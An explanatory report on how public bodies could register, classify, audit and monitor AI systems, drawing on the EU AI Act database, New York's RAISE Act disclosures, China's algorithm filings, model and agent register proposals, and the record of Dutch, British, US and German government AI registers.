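# Dedicated AI oversight bodies: how a regulator could register, classify, audit and monitor AI systems

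## What an AI oversight body does

An AI oversight body is a public authority, or an organisation acting under one, whose main task is to supervise AI systems, the models inside them or the companies that develop them. It can keep an official register of systems, classify them by the harm they might do, have them audited, decide whether some of them may go on sale, monitor them in use, and order changes or impose fines. Regulators of medicines, medical devices and financial firms have held similar powers for decades, and many proposals for AI borrow from them.

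The European Union's AI Act is the world's first comprehensive AI law, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*. It entered into force in August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. The Act bans a short list of practices, places heavy duties on systems in sensitive uses, leaves most other systems alone, and sets separate rules for general-purpose models.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, covers a much smaller group, large developers of the most capable models. It requires them to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers.

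### Three examples, and four things to oversee

Suppose an employer uses software to rank two thousand applications for a job. The software is an AI system, meaning a working product or service that uses AI. The company that developed it and sells it under its own name is the provider. The employer, which uses it in its own work, is the deployer. The provider knows what data went into the software, while the employer knows who got an interview.

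In the next case, the deployer is a hospital that uses an AI device to mark possible tumours on medical scans for a radiologist to review. The provider is selling into a field that has long had a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

The last example, a general-purpose model, can do many different tasks, and other companies can build their own systems on it, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or another tool for ranking applicants. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Some laws define them by the computing power used to train them.

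Anyone writing rules for these products has to decide whether to attach them to a use, a system, a model or a company. The EU Act attaches rules to a use when it classes CV-sorting software as high-risk because it is used in recruitment. If rules attach to a system, an official examines one version of a particular scan-reading product for a stated group of patients. Rules can also attach to a model before anyone knows which products will contain it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes a US Senate bill that would attach rules to companies. It would require the largest platforms, including those offering generative AI, to hold a licence to operate, and their executives to certify compliance every year.

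An oversight body can regulate uses, models or companies, but each choice leaves something out. A rule on hiring uses covers, on paper, a recruiter who pastes CVs into a general chatbot, but the oversight body may never hear of it. A rule on models covers the chatbot's developer, who may not know that anyone is using it to hire. A company licence isn't tied to any one product, so it doesn't lapse each time a product changes, but it also gives little evidence that a particular product works.

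### What the developer knows and the state does not

The developer of an AI system can see training data, failed tests and customer complaints that an applicant rejected by the system cannot. Guha and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists based mostly at Stanford, consider this imbalance a basic difficulty for any regulation of AI, because companies may learn of new risks as they build, while government lacks the means to identify, verify and act on those risks. The European Commission gives a related reason for the AI Act. People often cannot find out why a system reached a decision, so they struggle to tell whether it treated them unfairly.

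Andrew Tutt argued in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) that lawsuits, the usual remedy for harm, would work badly for harm caused by algorithms. If hiring software favours men, for example, the cause might be a design flaw, a programmer's typing error, bad training data, past discrimination that the data recorded accurately, or chance. An applicant with one rejection letter cannot tell which it is, but someone with the results for every applicant at fifty employers has a decent chance of finding out.

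Some harm also only becomes visible once many people use a product. Guha and colleagues note that a system trained in one setting can lose accuracy over time or with a new population. If an AI system that reads scans missed a few more tumours each year in one hospital, any single doctor could easily fail to notice. Even the developer of a frontier model does not fully know what it can do at release, because users can later make it more capable through further training, better instructions or extra software tools.

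Some harms involving AI may not need a law about AI. Guha and colleagues want policymakers to ask first whether a harm is specific to AI. Their example is the fear that chatbots will help people make biological weapons. They suggest that inspecting the laboratories that manufacture pathogens might do more to prevent this than restricting the chatbots.

### The functions, in the order a system meets them

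An oversight body has six functions: registration, classification, audit, permission, monitoring and enforcement. Each one produces information that the next one needs.

*Registration* comes first. The provider files specified information (its name, the product's name and version, and the product's purpose), and the body enters it in a register, an official list of systems, models or developers. The identity and stated purpose then pass to the next step.

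*Classification* places the software in a risk tier based on its stated purpose. The tier is a legal category that determines how strict the requirements for the software are. Choosing it takes considerable judgement. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, uses a list from the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin of what any risk-based regulator must do: decide who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, sort it into categories, and tie those categories to institutions and money. Once classified, the ranking software must meet requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human supervision.

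Those requirements become the criteria for an *audit*, a structured check that ends in a written finding. The auditor might compare the share of women and of men whom the software shortlists, and record the data behind the comparison. The oversight body then uses the finding to decide on *permission*. It can allow the software to go on sale, allow it only for certain jobs, or refuse. Most systems never need permission, but any permission granted specifies the approved version and the conditions attached to it.

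Post-market *monitoring* collects and analyses data on how a product performs after release, and compares it with that approved version. The data includes reports of serious incidents, which are failures or harms grave enough that the law requires someone to tell an authority. If the shortlists drift away from what the auditor found, the body has evidence for *enforcement*, which can mean an order to correct the software, a fine, or withdrawal from the market. The outcome should then go into the register, where the next employer can find it. An error near the start affects the later steps. For example, if a provider registers its ranking tool as a "document organiser", the tool may be placed in a lenient tier and never audited.

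Actual laws put these steps in different orders. As Fry describes the EU procedure, the provider of a high-risk system begins with a conformity assessment, which shows before sale that a product meets the legal requirements. The provider then enters the system in an EU database, signs a declaration and puts the system on the market. After that, authorities take over surveillance, deployers report serious incidents, and a substantially changed system must be assessed again. US medical device law instead starts by requiring manufacturers to register and list a device before selling it. Devices in the lowest risk class then face only general controls, while riskier ones may need the FDA's approval and a factory inspection. Manufacturers of devices in every class must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions.

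*The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model* (Gao, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into only three parts: registration and disclosure, monitoring, and enforcement, which includes audits. These labels matter less than the powers they describe. Guha and colleagues point out that an audit works as a licence if government must review it before a product can go on sale.

### Before release and after

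Registration, classification and permission mostly happen before an AI system is released. Monitoring and enforcement happen after release, and audits can happen before or after. Lawyers call rules that apply before release *ex ante* and rules that apply afterwards *ex post*.

Tutt argues for acting early on the grounds that developers can prevent many harms by careful design and testing, and that a court ruling after an accident is too blunt an instrument to keep unsafe products off the market. But Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, observe that developers revise AI systems constantly and that some systems keep learning from the data they encounter in use, so a system has probably changed by the time a human assessor finishes. They conclude that software will have to do the checking continuously. Even if that goes too far, these changes mean that a check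 before release is not enough on its own.

### An FDA for algorithms

Tutt, who had sketched the idea in a 2016 blog post, made one of the best-known proposals for a dedicated regulator. Companies would not be allowed to sell certain complex and dangerous algorithms until a federal agency had approved them. The developer would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that measures were in place against harmful misuse.

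Approval was the strictest option. Under the lightest, the agency would only set standards, sorting algorithms by how well people can predict and explain their behaviour and leaving the great majority alone. Between the two, it could require disclosure to the public or to a small group of outside experts. Tutt also offered sample standards. A self-driving car would have to be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure based on American roads in 2012. For software that screens job applicants, Tutt borrowed the "80 per cent rule" from US employment guidance, which compares groups' selection rates. If the software shortlists half of the men, it should shortlist at least 40 per cent of the women.

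The argument for doing this early comes from the history of the FDA, whose powers grew after disasters. A 1906 law covered little more than purity and labels. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing the mixture, and more than a hundred people died, most of them children. The following year, Congress gave the agency power to review drugs before sale. Strict rules on clinical trials came only after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children worldwide. Tutt expected the regulation of algorithms to follow the same course unless Congress acted first. He also thought the comparison apt because doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing exactly how they work.

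The comparison with FDA approval works well for the scan reader, since the FDA already regulates such devices. It fits a frontier model much less well, because the standard "safe and effective for its intended use" assumes an intended use, and a general-purpose model has thousands or none. The AI Now Institute also warns, in *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*, that approval could decay into "check-box certification", draw attention away from existing enforcement powers, and give industry an opening to capture the regulator. The US government has taken a different approach. According to the Hoover Institution, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for frontier developers to share models with federal evaluators, and expressly ruled out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

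### Can it be done? The test of Guha and colleagues

Guha and colleagues judge any proposal of this kind on its technical and institutional feasibility. A proposal is technically feasible if engineers have agreed on methods for doing what the rule requires, and institutionally feasible if the executive branch has the capacity to write the rule and carry it out. They mostly set aside political feasibility, such as whether Congress would pass the law.

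A rule can be technically hard or impossible to implement for several reasons. The technology it requires may not exist or may be unreliable. For example, experts disagree about whether AI-written text can be reliably watermarked. The rule's goal may have competing definitions, as fairness does. The available methods may also conflict with other goals, as when testing for racial bias requires data on race that privacy rules discourage collecting.

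They apply the test to four tools, which they classify roughly as follows.

| Tool | Information goes to the public | Government reviews or approves | Applies before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Yes | No | No |
| Registration | No | To a limited extent | Yes |
| Licensing | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Audit | No | Yes | No |

Disclosure rules can require information that nobody is able to collect, and an agency needs expertise to know whether what it receives is true, even though disclosure looks like the least expensive option. Registration has the same weakness. Guha and colleagues compare it to the US database in which sponsors of clinical trials must post results. In one sample, almost 55 per cent of trials broke the reporting rules, and officials were reluctant to impose penalties. Registering models by capability is also technically difficult because researchers have no agreed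 way to measure risks such as catastrophic risk.

Licensing depends on standards set before the product exists. Crash tests work because engineers know what car crashes look like, but no one can list the situations a frontier model will encounter. Regulators must also decide which updates are big enough to need a new licence. Stanford HAI's policy brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, estimates that setting up the necessary agency and standards would take "months, if not years". These difficulties are greatest for general-purpose models and much smaller for narrow products with a known use, such as the 950 AI-enabled medical devices the FDA had authorised by August 2024.

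It is hard to decide what an audit should measure. Guha and colleagues object that Tutt's 80 per cent rule is only guidance, that it does not cover all of discrimination law, and that companies commonly satisfy it by deleting information that correlates with sex or race, which may be the information that best predicts who can do the job. New York City, which requires bias audits of hiring software, twice delayed enforcing its law because so many people asked what the audit had to contain. Finding suitable auditors is also difficult. Guha and colleagues found no US agency ready to do the work, and outside auditors are hard to keep independent of the companies they examine.

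Much of this evidence comes from outside AI, and the article dates from December 2024, before most of the EU Act's duties applied. It is more convincing about where such schemes tend to fail than about whether they must fail. Guha and colleagues oppose a single new AI regulator, but they favour a system for reporting harmful incidents first, and then a body to supervise private auditors. They think government could run the reporting system with limited technical staff and learn from it about risks that nobody had thought to include on a form.

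## What goes into a register of AI systems, models and developers

A regulator learns from a register only what its forms require and what companies choose to write in them. Three governments have adopted compulsory registers that cover AI, and they differ in what they list. The EU's database lists systems, New York's lists companies, and China keeps one list of algorithms and another of generative AI services.

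| | EU database | New York disclosure statement | China's filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry covers | An AI system in a sensitive use | A large frontier developer | An algorithm or a generative AI service |
| Who files | The provider, and any public body that uses the system | The developer | The company offering the service |
| When | Before sale or first use | Before work on a frontier model in the state, then at least every two years | Within ten working days of launch for algorithms, before launch for generative AI |
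| Who can read it | Anyone, except for a restricted section | Anyone can read the list of filers | Anyone can read the published lists |
| Penalty for not filing | A fine, and public bodies may not use the system | $1,000 a day | A warning, a fine or suspension |

### An entry in the EU database

The EU database covers the sensitive uses in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment, education and policing, so the applicant-ranking software belongs in it. The scan reader usually does not, because the Act applies to it through medical device law, which has its own EU database. General-purpose models have no separate entries either.

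The European Commission has put a trial version of the database online. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions* for that version, a company first registers itself and proves its identity, with documents that vary by country. It then completes an online form for each system and must supply the instructions for use and the declaration of conformity, in which the provider states that the system meets the Act's requirements.

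The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the thirteen items on the form for a high-risk system. Several only identify the provider, its representatives and the product. The more informative ones cover the system's intended purpose, the data it uses, broadly how it works, and the countries where it is available. The provider must also state whether the system is on the market, withdrawn or recalled, and must keep all of this up to date. No item requires test results. Any results are most likely to be in the instructions for use, because the Act requires these to state how accurate the system is.

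Deployers register only if they are public authorities, EU institutions or organisations acting for them. Their form has five items, including a link to the provider's entry and a summary of the deployer's assessment of how the system may affect people's fundamental rights. Anyone will be able to look up whether a city council ranks its applicants with software, but a supermarket chain that ranks fifty times as many doesn't have to register. The database will show almost nothing about deployment by private companies, although the European Commission promises "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU" on the trial version's home page, *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*.

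The trial version also has a public table of deployments, the European Commission's *Deployments*, which shows each system's name, deployer, area of use and status, along with a date. Its 22 entries look like test data, since one has a border agency in Stockholm running an "AI Agriculture Monitor".

The European Commission's *Article 71* requires most of the database to be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable, so a researcher could download it and count the systems in each field. If a provider is still testing a system in real conditions outside an official test scheme, only the Commission and market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that check products on sale) can see the system's entry, unless the provider agrees to publish it.

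Under the Act, a provider that fails to register a high-risk system risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. If a public authority finds that a high-risk system it wants to use is missing from the database, it must not use the system and must tell the provider or distributor, but private buyers have no equivalent duty.

### Police, borders and power grids

Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The entries are also shorter, because the provider leaves out the description of the system's data and logic, any certificate from an outside testing organisation, the declaration of conformity and the instructions. A police force or border agency that uses the system leaves out its summaries of the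 effects on fundamental rights and data protection.

The need to keep information from the public can explain why access is restricted, but not why supervisors should receive less of it. An official who looks up a tool for assessing asylum claims will find less about how it works than the public can find about hiring software. The official can still demand documents under other powers, but has to know what to ask for.

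Providers register AI systems nationally, not in the EU database, if the systems serve as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 49 covers this in one sentence, with no list of fields and no rule about who may read the national lists. Anyone who wanted to know how many European power grids depend on the same AI product might have to ask 27 governments and reconcile their answers.

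### When the provider says a system is not high-risk

A provider must register a system that serves a use listed in Annex III even if it concludes that the system isn't high-risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission had proposed dropping this duty. Industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators feared an enforcement loophole, according to *A view from Brussels*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Lawmakers kept the duty, as the law firm Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* also reports, but shortened the registration form.

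The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), describes registration of these systems as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but it removes two required items to lower costs. The old wording, still shown in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII*, required a short summary of the grounds for treating the system as not high-risk and a list of the EU countries where it was available. The provider now names only the legal condition it relies on. It must still write down its full assessment, which national authorities can request.

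The table below shows two entries an invented provider might file for its ranking software. The first column of answers is the full entry. The second is the shortened entry it might file if it presented the product as a tool for organising documents.

| Item | Full entry | Shortened entry |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Tallwood Software GmbH, Hamburg | Tallwood Software GmbH, Hamburg |
| System | ShortRank 4 | ShortRank 4 |
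| Intended purpose | Ranks job applicants for review by a recruiter | Organises application documents for a recruiter |
| Data and logic | CVs and job descriptions; scores how well each applicant matches the job | No such item |
| Reason it is not high-risk | No such item | Narrow procedural task |
| Status | On the market | On the market |
| Outside certificate | Not applicable | No such item |
| Countries | Germany, Austria, Poland | Deleted in July 2026 |
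| Declaration of conformity | Attached | No such item |
| Instructions for use | Attached | No such item |

Suppose ShortRank tends to rank women lower for warehouse jobs. From the full entry, an official in Warsaw could learn that the product is on sale in Poland and what it does with a CV, but not which private employers use it, how many people it has ranked, or what share of the women reached an interview. The entry also has no field for the underlying model. If ShortRank runs on another company's general-purpose model and that model turns out to have a fault, the official has no reliable way to find every product in the database that uses it.

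The shortened entry gives the official much less information. She can request the provider's assessment, but she first needs a reason to pick this entry over the others, and she can't filter the list for products available in Poland. Cutting the summary of grounds is defensible, since a few sentences from a company about its own product were never strong evidence. The case for cutting the list of countries is weaker, because a provider could fill it in within a minute and it showed each national authority which entries concerned its country.

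The gap is even wider for police and migration systems. If a provider in these fields declares its system not high-risk, the restricted entry doesn't even include the condition the provider relies on. Article 49 is also untidily drafted, since it still requires the entry to include the list of countries, an item that no longer exists.

### A duty that may have started before the database

It is unclear when providers must begin to register. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act as a whole says the obligations for the high-risk systems in Annex III start on 2 December 2027. But the July amendment postponed only three sections of the relevant chapter, and the duty to register is in a different section. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 49* still gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date.

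The database is late. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reported that the Commission would not set it up until the second half of 2027. Read literally, the Act has required companies since August 2026 to register in a database that does not yet work. A provider could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. That reading seems more workable, though the amendment does not settle the point.

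### New York registers the company

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in New York unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid their share of oversight costs. The responsible state office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

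The statement must give the developer's identity, every name it trades under, its main address, its New York offices and three people whom officials can contact. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, or who did in the previous five years. A developer that is publicly traded, or whose ultimate parent is, lists only holders of at least 50 per cent. A listed developer with many small shareholders might therefore name nobody, although a subsidiary of a listed group would name its parent.

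Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or any reported fact changes materially. The office publishes a list of developers that have filed, without their contact details. The section does not make clear whether the public will see who owns the developers.

A developer that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, on top of any assessment it owes and any other penalty under the Act. A full year comes to $365,000, which is not much to a company that can afford to train a frontier model. The opening prohibition is stronger, at least on paper, because a developer without a current statement is breaking the law by operating in the state. But Section 1428 does not expressly allow the office to reject a complete statement because it considers a model dangerous, so filing is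 a condition of doing business that falls far short of FDA-style approval.

None of the items listed in the statute is about the model, so a developer can meet those requirements without naming its models or stating how much computing power it used to train them. However, the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", so officials could add questions about models without going back to the legislature.

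### China's filings and how close they come to approval

In March 2022, China began requiring companies to file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, if their recommendation services can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Companies must file within ten working days of launch. They submit the company's name, the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. If the file is complete, the regulator has thirty working days to issue a number, which the company must display on its website or app. A company that fails to file can receive a warning and, if it still refuses, a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

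The procedure is heavier for generative AI services offered to the public. The interim measures that took effect in August 2023 require a security assessment as well as the algorithm filing, and in practice the company also files the service itself through the regulator's provincial office. In February 2024, a Chinese standards committee set out what the assessment should contain. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample, at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse. Officials also run their own tests, as the Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024).

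By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 generative AI services, 238 of them during that year. Local offices had registered another 105 applications that ran on models already on the list. Three months later the regulator's total had risen to 346.

In Chinese administrative law, a filing is a notification, not a licence. This is accurate for recommendation algorithms, which companies file after launch. For generative AI, a filing amounts to permission, because a company cannot lawfully offer its chatbot to the public until the filing goes through, and the regulator can send the application back. This applies only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that uses a model purely for its own work does not have to file.

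China has shown that an agency can examine several hundred generative AI services before release. These examinations mostly cover content, including political content. Counting unacceptable answers is much easier than finding out whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, so reviews would take longer if officials had to assess that risk.

### Proposals to register models

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), proposed a register whose entries would be individual models. Developers of large generative models would register them with a national body and give that body details about them in confidence. The government would then at least know which models existed before it decided what further rules they needed.

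*AI Model Registries* (2024), by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, sets out a more detailed proposal, in which each entry covers the model's architecture and size, and the computing power and data used to train it. The paper also considers which evaluations of a model's abilities are mature enough to include. Developers would be pushed to register mainly by a rule that other companies could use or supply only registered models, which would leave unregistered models with no lawful market.

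The evaluations are probably the weak point. A developer can count the operations in a training run, but researchers have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, as Guha and colleagues objected. Enforcement through customers also depends on how the model reaches them. It should work well where a company runs the model on its own computers and sells access, but once a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can copy them, alter them and run the result under another name.

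A sample entry for an invented frontier developer shows how little the New York statement and a model register would overlap.

| Item | New York statement | Model register on the lines of McKernon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Northlight Labs, Inc. | Northlight Labs, Inc. |
| Offices | San Francisco; Manhattan | Not central to the proposal |
| Owners | One founder with 14%; two funds with 22% and 9%; a former investor with 6% | Not central to the proposal |
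| Model | Not on the statutory list | NL-5 |
| Architecture and size | Not on the statutory list | Transformer, 2 trillion parameters |
| Training computation | Not on the statutory list | 4 × 10²⁶ operations |
| Training data | Not on the statutory list | Web text, licensed books, machine-written text |
| Evaluations | Not on the statutory list | Results of tests that are mature enough to use |

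An official who hears of a problem at Northlight can use the New York statement to find out whom to call and who controls the company, but not how many frontier models it has. The model register would list NL-5 and its approximate size. It would not show what users have got the model to do since the tests, or how many altered copies are in circulation.

She would not find the hiring software either. NL-5's entry does not list the products that run on the model, and ShortRank's entry in the EU database has no item for the model it runs on, so nobody could use the two registers together to trace a fault between the model and the software. Neither register includes the recruiter who pastes CVs into a general chatbot.

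### Proposals to register agents

An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal, such as booking a flight or paying an invoice, without a person approving each step. People who deal with an agent may want to know whose it is. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 that would create a public register of companies that provide such agents. *Senate AI AGENT Act Would Force Agent Providers to Register* (2026), an article from the AI consultancy Enterprise DNA, describes how the register would work.

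A provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, before its agent could act for users on large online platforms. It would also have to keep a real-time record of everything the agent did and show it to the user on request. Platforms with at least 50 million US customers would have to admit registered agents on fair terms, but could turn away agents from unregistered providers. Access to the platforms would thus give providers a reason to register, whereas developers in New York file mainly to comply with the law.

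The entry would identify the provider rather than each agent. According to Enterprise DNA, critics also note that the draft assumes a separate company stands between the user and the platform. The draft fits less well where a business builds its own agent, or where several agents pass a task from one to another.

A more ambitious scheme would give each agent its own entry. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that technical protocols can already establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a tool, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes registering AI systems as legal objects, each tied to at least one identified person or company. Software would check an agent's actions against the applicable legal terms as the agent worked, and the responsible person could revoke its authority.

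That would show whose agent it is, but only for agents inside the scheme. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits, and leave testing it in practice as an open question. The number of entries could also be a problem. Their definition of an agent includes one created by another agent, even if it is a copy of its creator, so a single company might need thousands of entries in an afternoon. Many of those agents might finish their work and disappear before any official could look them up.

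## What existing registers have achieved

The EU database for high-risk AI has no results to judge yet, but older registers do. Cities and national governments have published lists of their own algorithms since 2020, and regulators of medical devices and mortgage lenders have run larger registers for longer.

Compulsory lists of government AI remain rare. In an OECD survey of 36 countries, cited in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026), 35 used AI in government, but only three reported a list that agencies had to fill. Another ten had voluntary lists.

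### Amsterdam and Helsinki

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in September 2020. The philosopher Luciano Floridi soon welcomed them as a way for residents to watch, and so influence, the AI their cities used. Cath and Jansen replied in *Dutch Comfort* (2021) that there was very little to watch. Helsinki's register had five entries, mainly about chatbots. Amsterdam's had three, which covered software for checking parked cars, sending complaints about public spaces to the right department, and estimating which homes were being illegally let to tourists.

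Neither city listed any welfare or policing systems, although a Dutch court had ruled against a national system for detecting welfare fraud. The Dutch government also fell in 2021 after tax officials, relying on automated systems, wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Filing was voluntary, and Amsterdam listed only the municipality's own systems, so its parking entry left out the scanning cars that private companies drove. During 2021 the city removed two entries from the register's main page, and Cath and Jansen could not find out why. One described software that recognised people by their walk, which the city had tested for enforcing social distancing during the pandemic.

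Cath and Jansen were partly wrong to expect that the most sensitive uses would never appear in registers. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied the register of an unnamed Dutch city. One of the register's 20 entries, labelled "high risk", is a tool that caseworkers use to decide who can receive welfare benefits.

### The Dutch national register

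The Dutch national register opened in December 2022 with 109 entries and had 291 by February 2024 (Gemeente.nu, *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes*, 2024). The interior ministry told parliament that the total rose from 675 to 1,000 between January and September 2025 (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). Das and Guha counted 1,507 entries in the summer of 2026.

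The growth was uneven. In early 2024, four large cities accounted for 118 of the 291 entries, and about forty other municipalities had filed between one and five each. For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people from the bodies that file entries and from the watchdogs and supervisors meant to use them. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reports that her study found more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and only 5 per cent of entries included an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights.

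Central government did no better. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems they were using or had used. Only about 22 of these, or 5 per cent, were in the register. That figure overstates the gap, because 167 of the systems were still experiments and the organisations had dropped another 141. The rules also did not require an entry for every system, as DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024) points out. But even if all 22 were among the remaining 125, the public could look up fewer than one in five of those.

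In 2025 the justice and asylum ministries told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that they were obliged to publish 32 algorithms and AI systems. They had published 14 of them, including three of the ten high-risk AI systems, and planned to publish the rest by the end of the year. They had also published 18 that they had no obligation to publish. This brought their total to 32 entries, so a count alone could suggest that they had met their obligation.

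Sometimes an organisation has to search for its own algorithms. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency had four in the register when it set up a task force, which found 38 in operation and published nine of them, according to another paper sent to the Tweede Kamer.

The people who might hold officials to account have found the entries of little help. Watchdogs and supervisors told Nieuwenhuizen that the register was not useful to them. De Troya and colleagues cite Rotterdam's auditors, who could not work out whom their city's register was meant to inform.

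Even a detailed register entry can miss hazards, as the welfare tool's does. The entry names the data the tool uses and the laws it applies, explains the caseworker's role and the complaints procedure, and mentions two impact assessments. De Troya and colleagues asked eight people from the municipality, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups to map how the tool worked in practice. Their contributions pointed to hazards that the researchers could not have seen from the register alone, such as people losing benefits they were due, the tool getting worse over time, and claimants having no way to contest a wrong decision. The study was small and covered only one tool, but an inspector would want to know about these hazards.

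Filing seems to affect officials, because they have to ask whether a system is justified, what law permits it and who manages its risks. Nieuwenhuizen calls the register "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for this reason. An official at the Dutch competition regulator, which had 15 algorithms in the register, told NL Digital Government, a government information site, that registering had forced the regulator to decide what it counted as an algorithm. An agency could get much of this benefit from an unpublished list.

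The Dutch are still debating whether to make registration a legal duty. The government's *About the Algorithm Register* page once said that a duty was coming. In September 2025 the responsible minister decided against one for the time being and instead asked government auditors to check the quality and completeness of the entries. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, rated progress on registration as insufficient in its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), blamed the near absence of any obligation, and called for one quickly. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) also wants a duty, but its own research suggests that one would not be enough. It found that municipalities had sometimes done no impact assessment, or only a very limited one, so they would have little or no assessment to publish.

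### Britain and the United States

Britain introduced a standard form for recording government algorithms in 2021 and made it compulsory for central departments in 2024. By mid-2026 there were 133 records, and Das and Guha found almost every field filled in. The US federal inventory had 3,611 records, but on average they contained only 55 per cent of the information the form provided for.

The British record looks better partly because the American form requires so much information. Das and Guha sorted the contents of the registers into 23 kinds of information. The US inventory covered 21 of them and was the only register with a field for how a person can appeal. Argentina's entries were all complete, but its form covered only five kinds.

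A register can also omit systems, even if its entries are complete. Das and Guha compared national registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, a separate catalogue of government technology in Europe. The catalogue had 135 British records, but they could match only six to the British register. For the Netherlands they matched nine of 168, and for Norway 48 of 65. They will have missed some matches because the same system can have different names in two places, and the catalogue may include projects that no British rule covers. Even so, the overlaps of about 5 per cent in Britain and the Netherlands are far too low to treat either the registers or the catalogue as complete.

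### An audit of two German platforms

Germany has no national register, so Peljto and colleagues audited the two platforms closest to one, both of which rely on voluntary filing. The Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten (MaKI, "marketplace of AI opportunities") presents itself as the transparency register for the federal administration. The Plattform Lernende Systeme ("learning systems platform") lists 1,305 AI projects, mostly from research and industry.

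The reviewers based their checklists on a 2025 proposal by a researcher named Lorenz for what a German register should contain. Using only what any visitor to each platform could see, they marked each item as met, partly met, not met or impossible to judge from outside. They grouped the results under goals such as transparency, public trust and compatibility with the EU database.

Both platforms did reasonably well on basic facts, such as what a system is for and who is responsible for it, but much worse on risk. The Plattform Lernende Systeme published nothing about risk, and MaKI gave a risk classification without explaining the basis for it. MaKI's fields for data protection assessments were blank for every system the auditors looked at, with no reason given. Neither platform had a developed process for the public to report mistakes in entries. The auditors could not tell how thoroughly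 entries were checked or how often they were updated.

Peljto and colleagues warn that their overall scores count every item equally, so a missing logo weighs as much as a missing assessment of fundamental rights. MaKI's blank fields matter more, given its stated purpose, than the low marks of the Plattform Lernende Systeme, which was never meant to supervise government. MaKI has at least grown, from 46 working applications in January 2025 to 115 in May 2026, when it also listed 205 that agencies were planning or winding down.

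### Medical devices: a number on every product

In 2013 the FDA began requiring manufacturers to put a unique device identifier on their medical devices, starting with the riskiest. One part of the identifier shows the manufacturer and model, and the other shows details such as the batch, serial number or expiry date. Manufacturers send the model part, with a description of the device, to a public FDA database that now has millions of entries. Software also gets an identifier, which a program for reading hospital scans, for example, can display on its start-up screen or in a menu. A new version needs a new identifier.

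The identifier gives people a reason to use the database during ordinary work. A nurse can scan the code on an implant into the patient's record, and if the manufacturer later recalls that model, the hospital can search for everyone who has it. The search works only if the hospital recorded the code. For years, US insurance claims had no place for the code, so researchers could not use claims data to find out which brand of implant failed most often.

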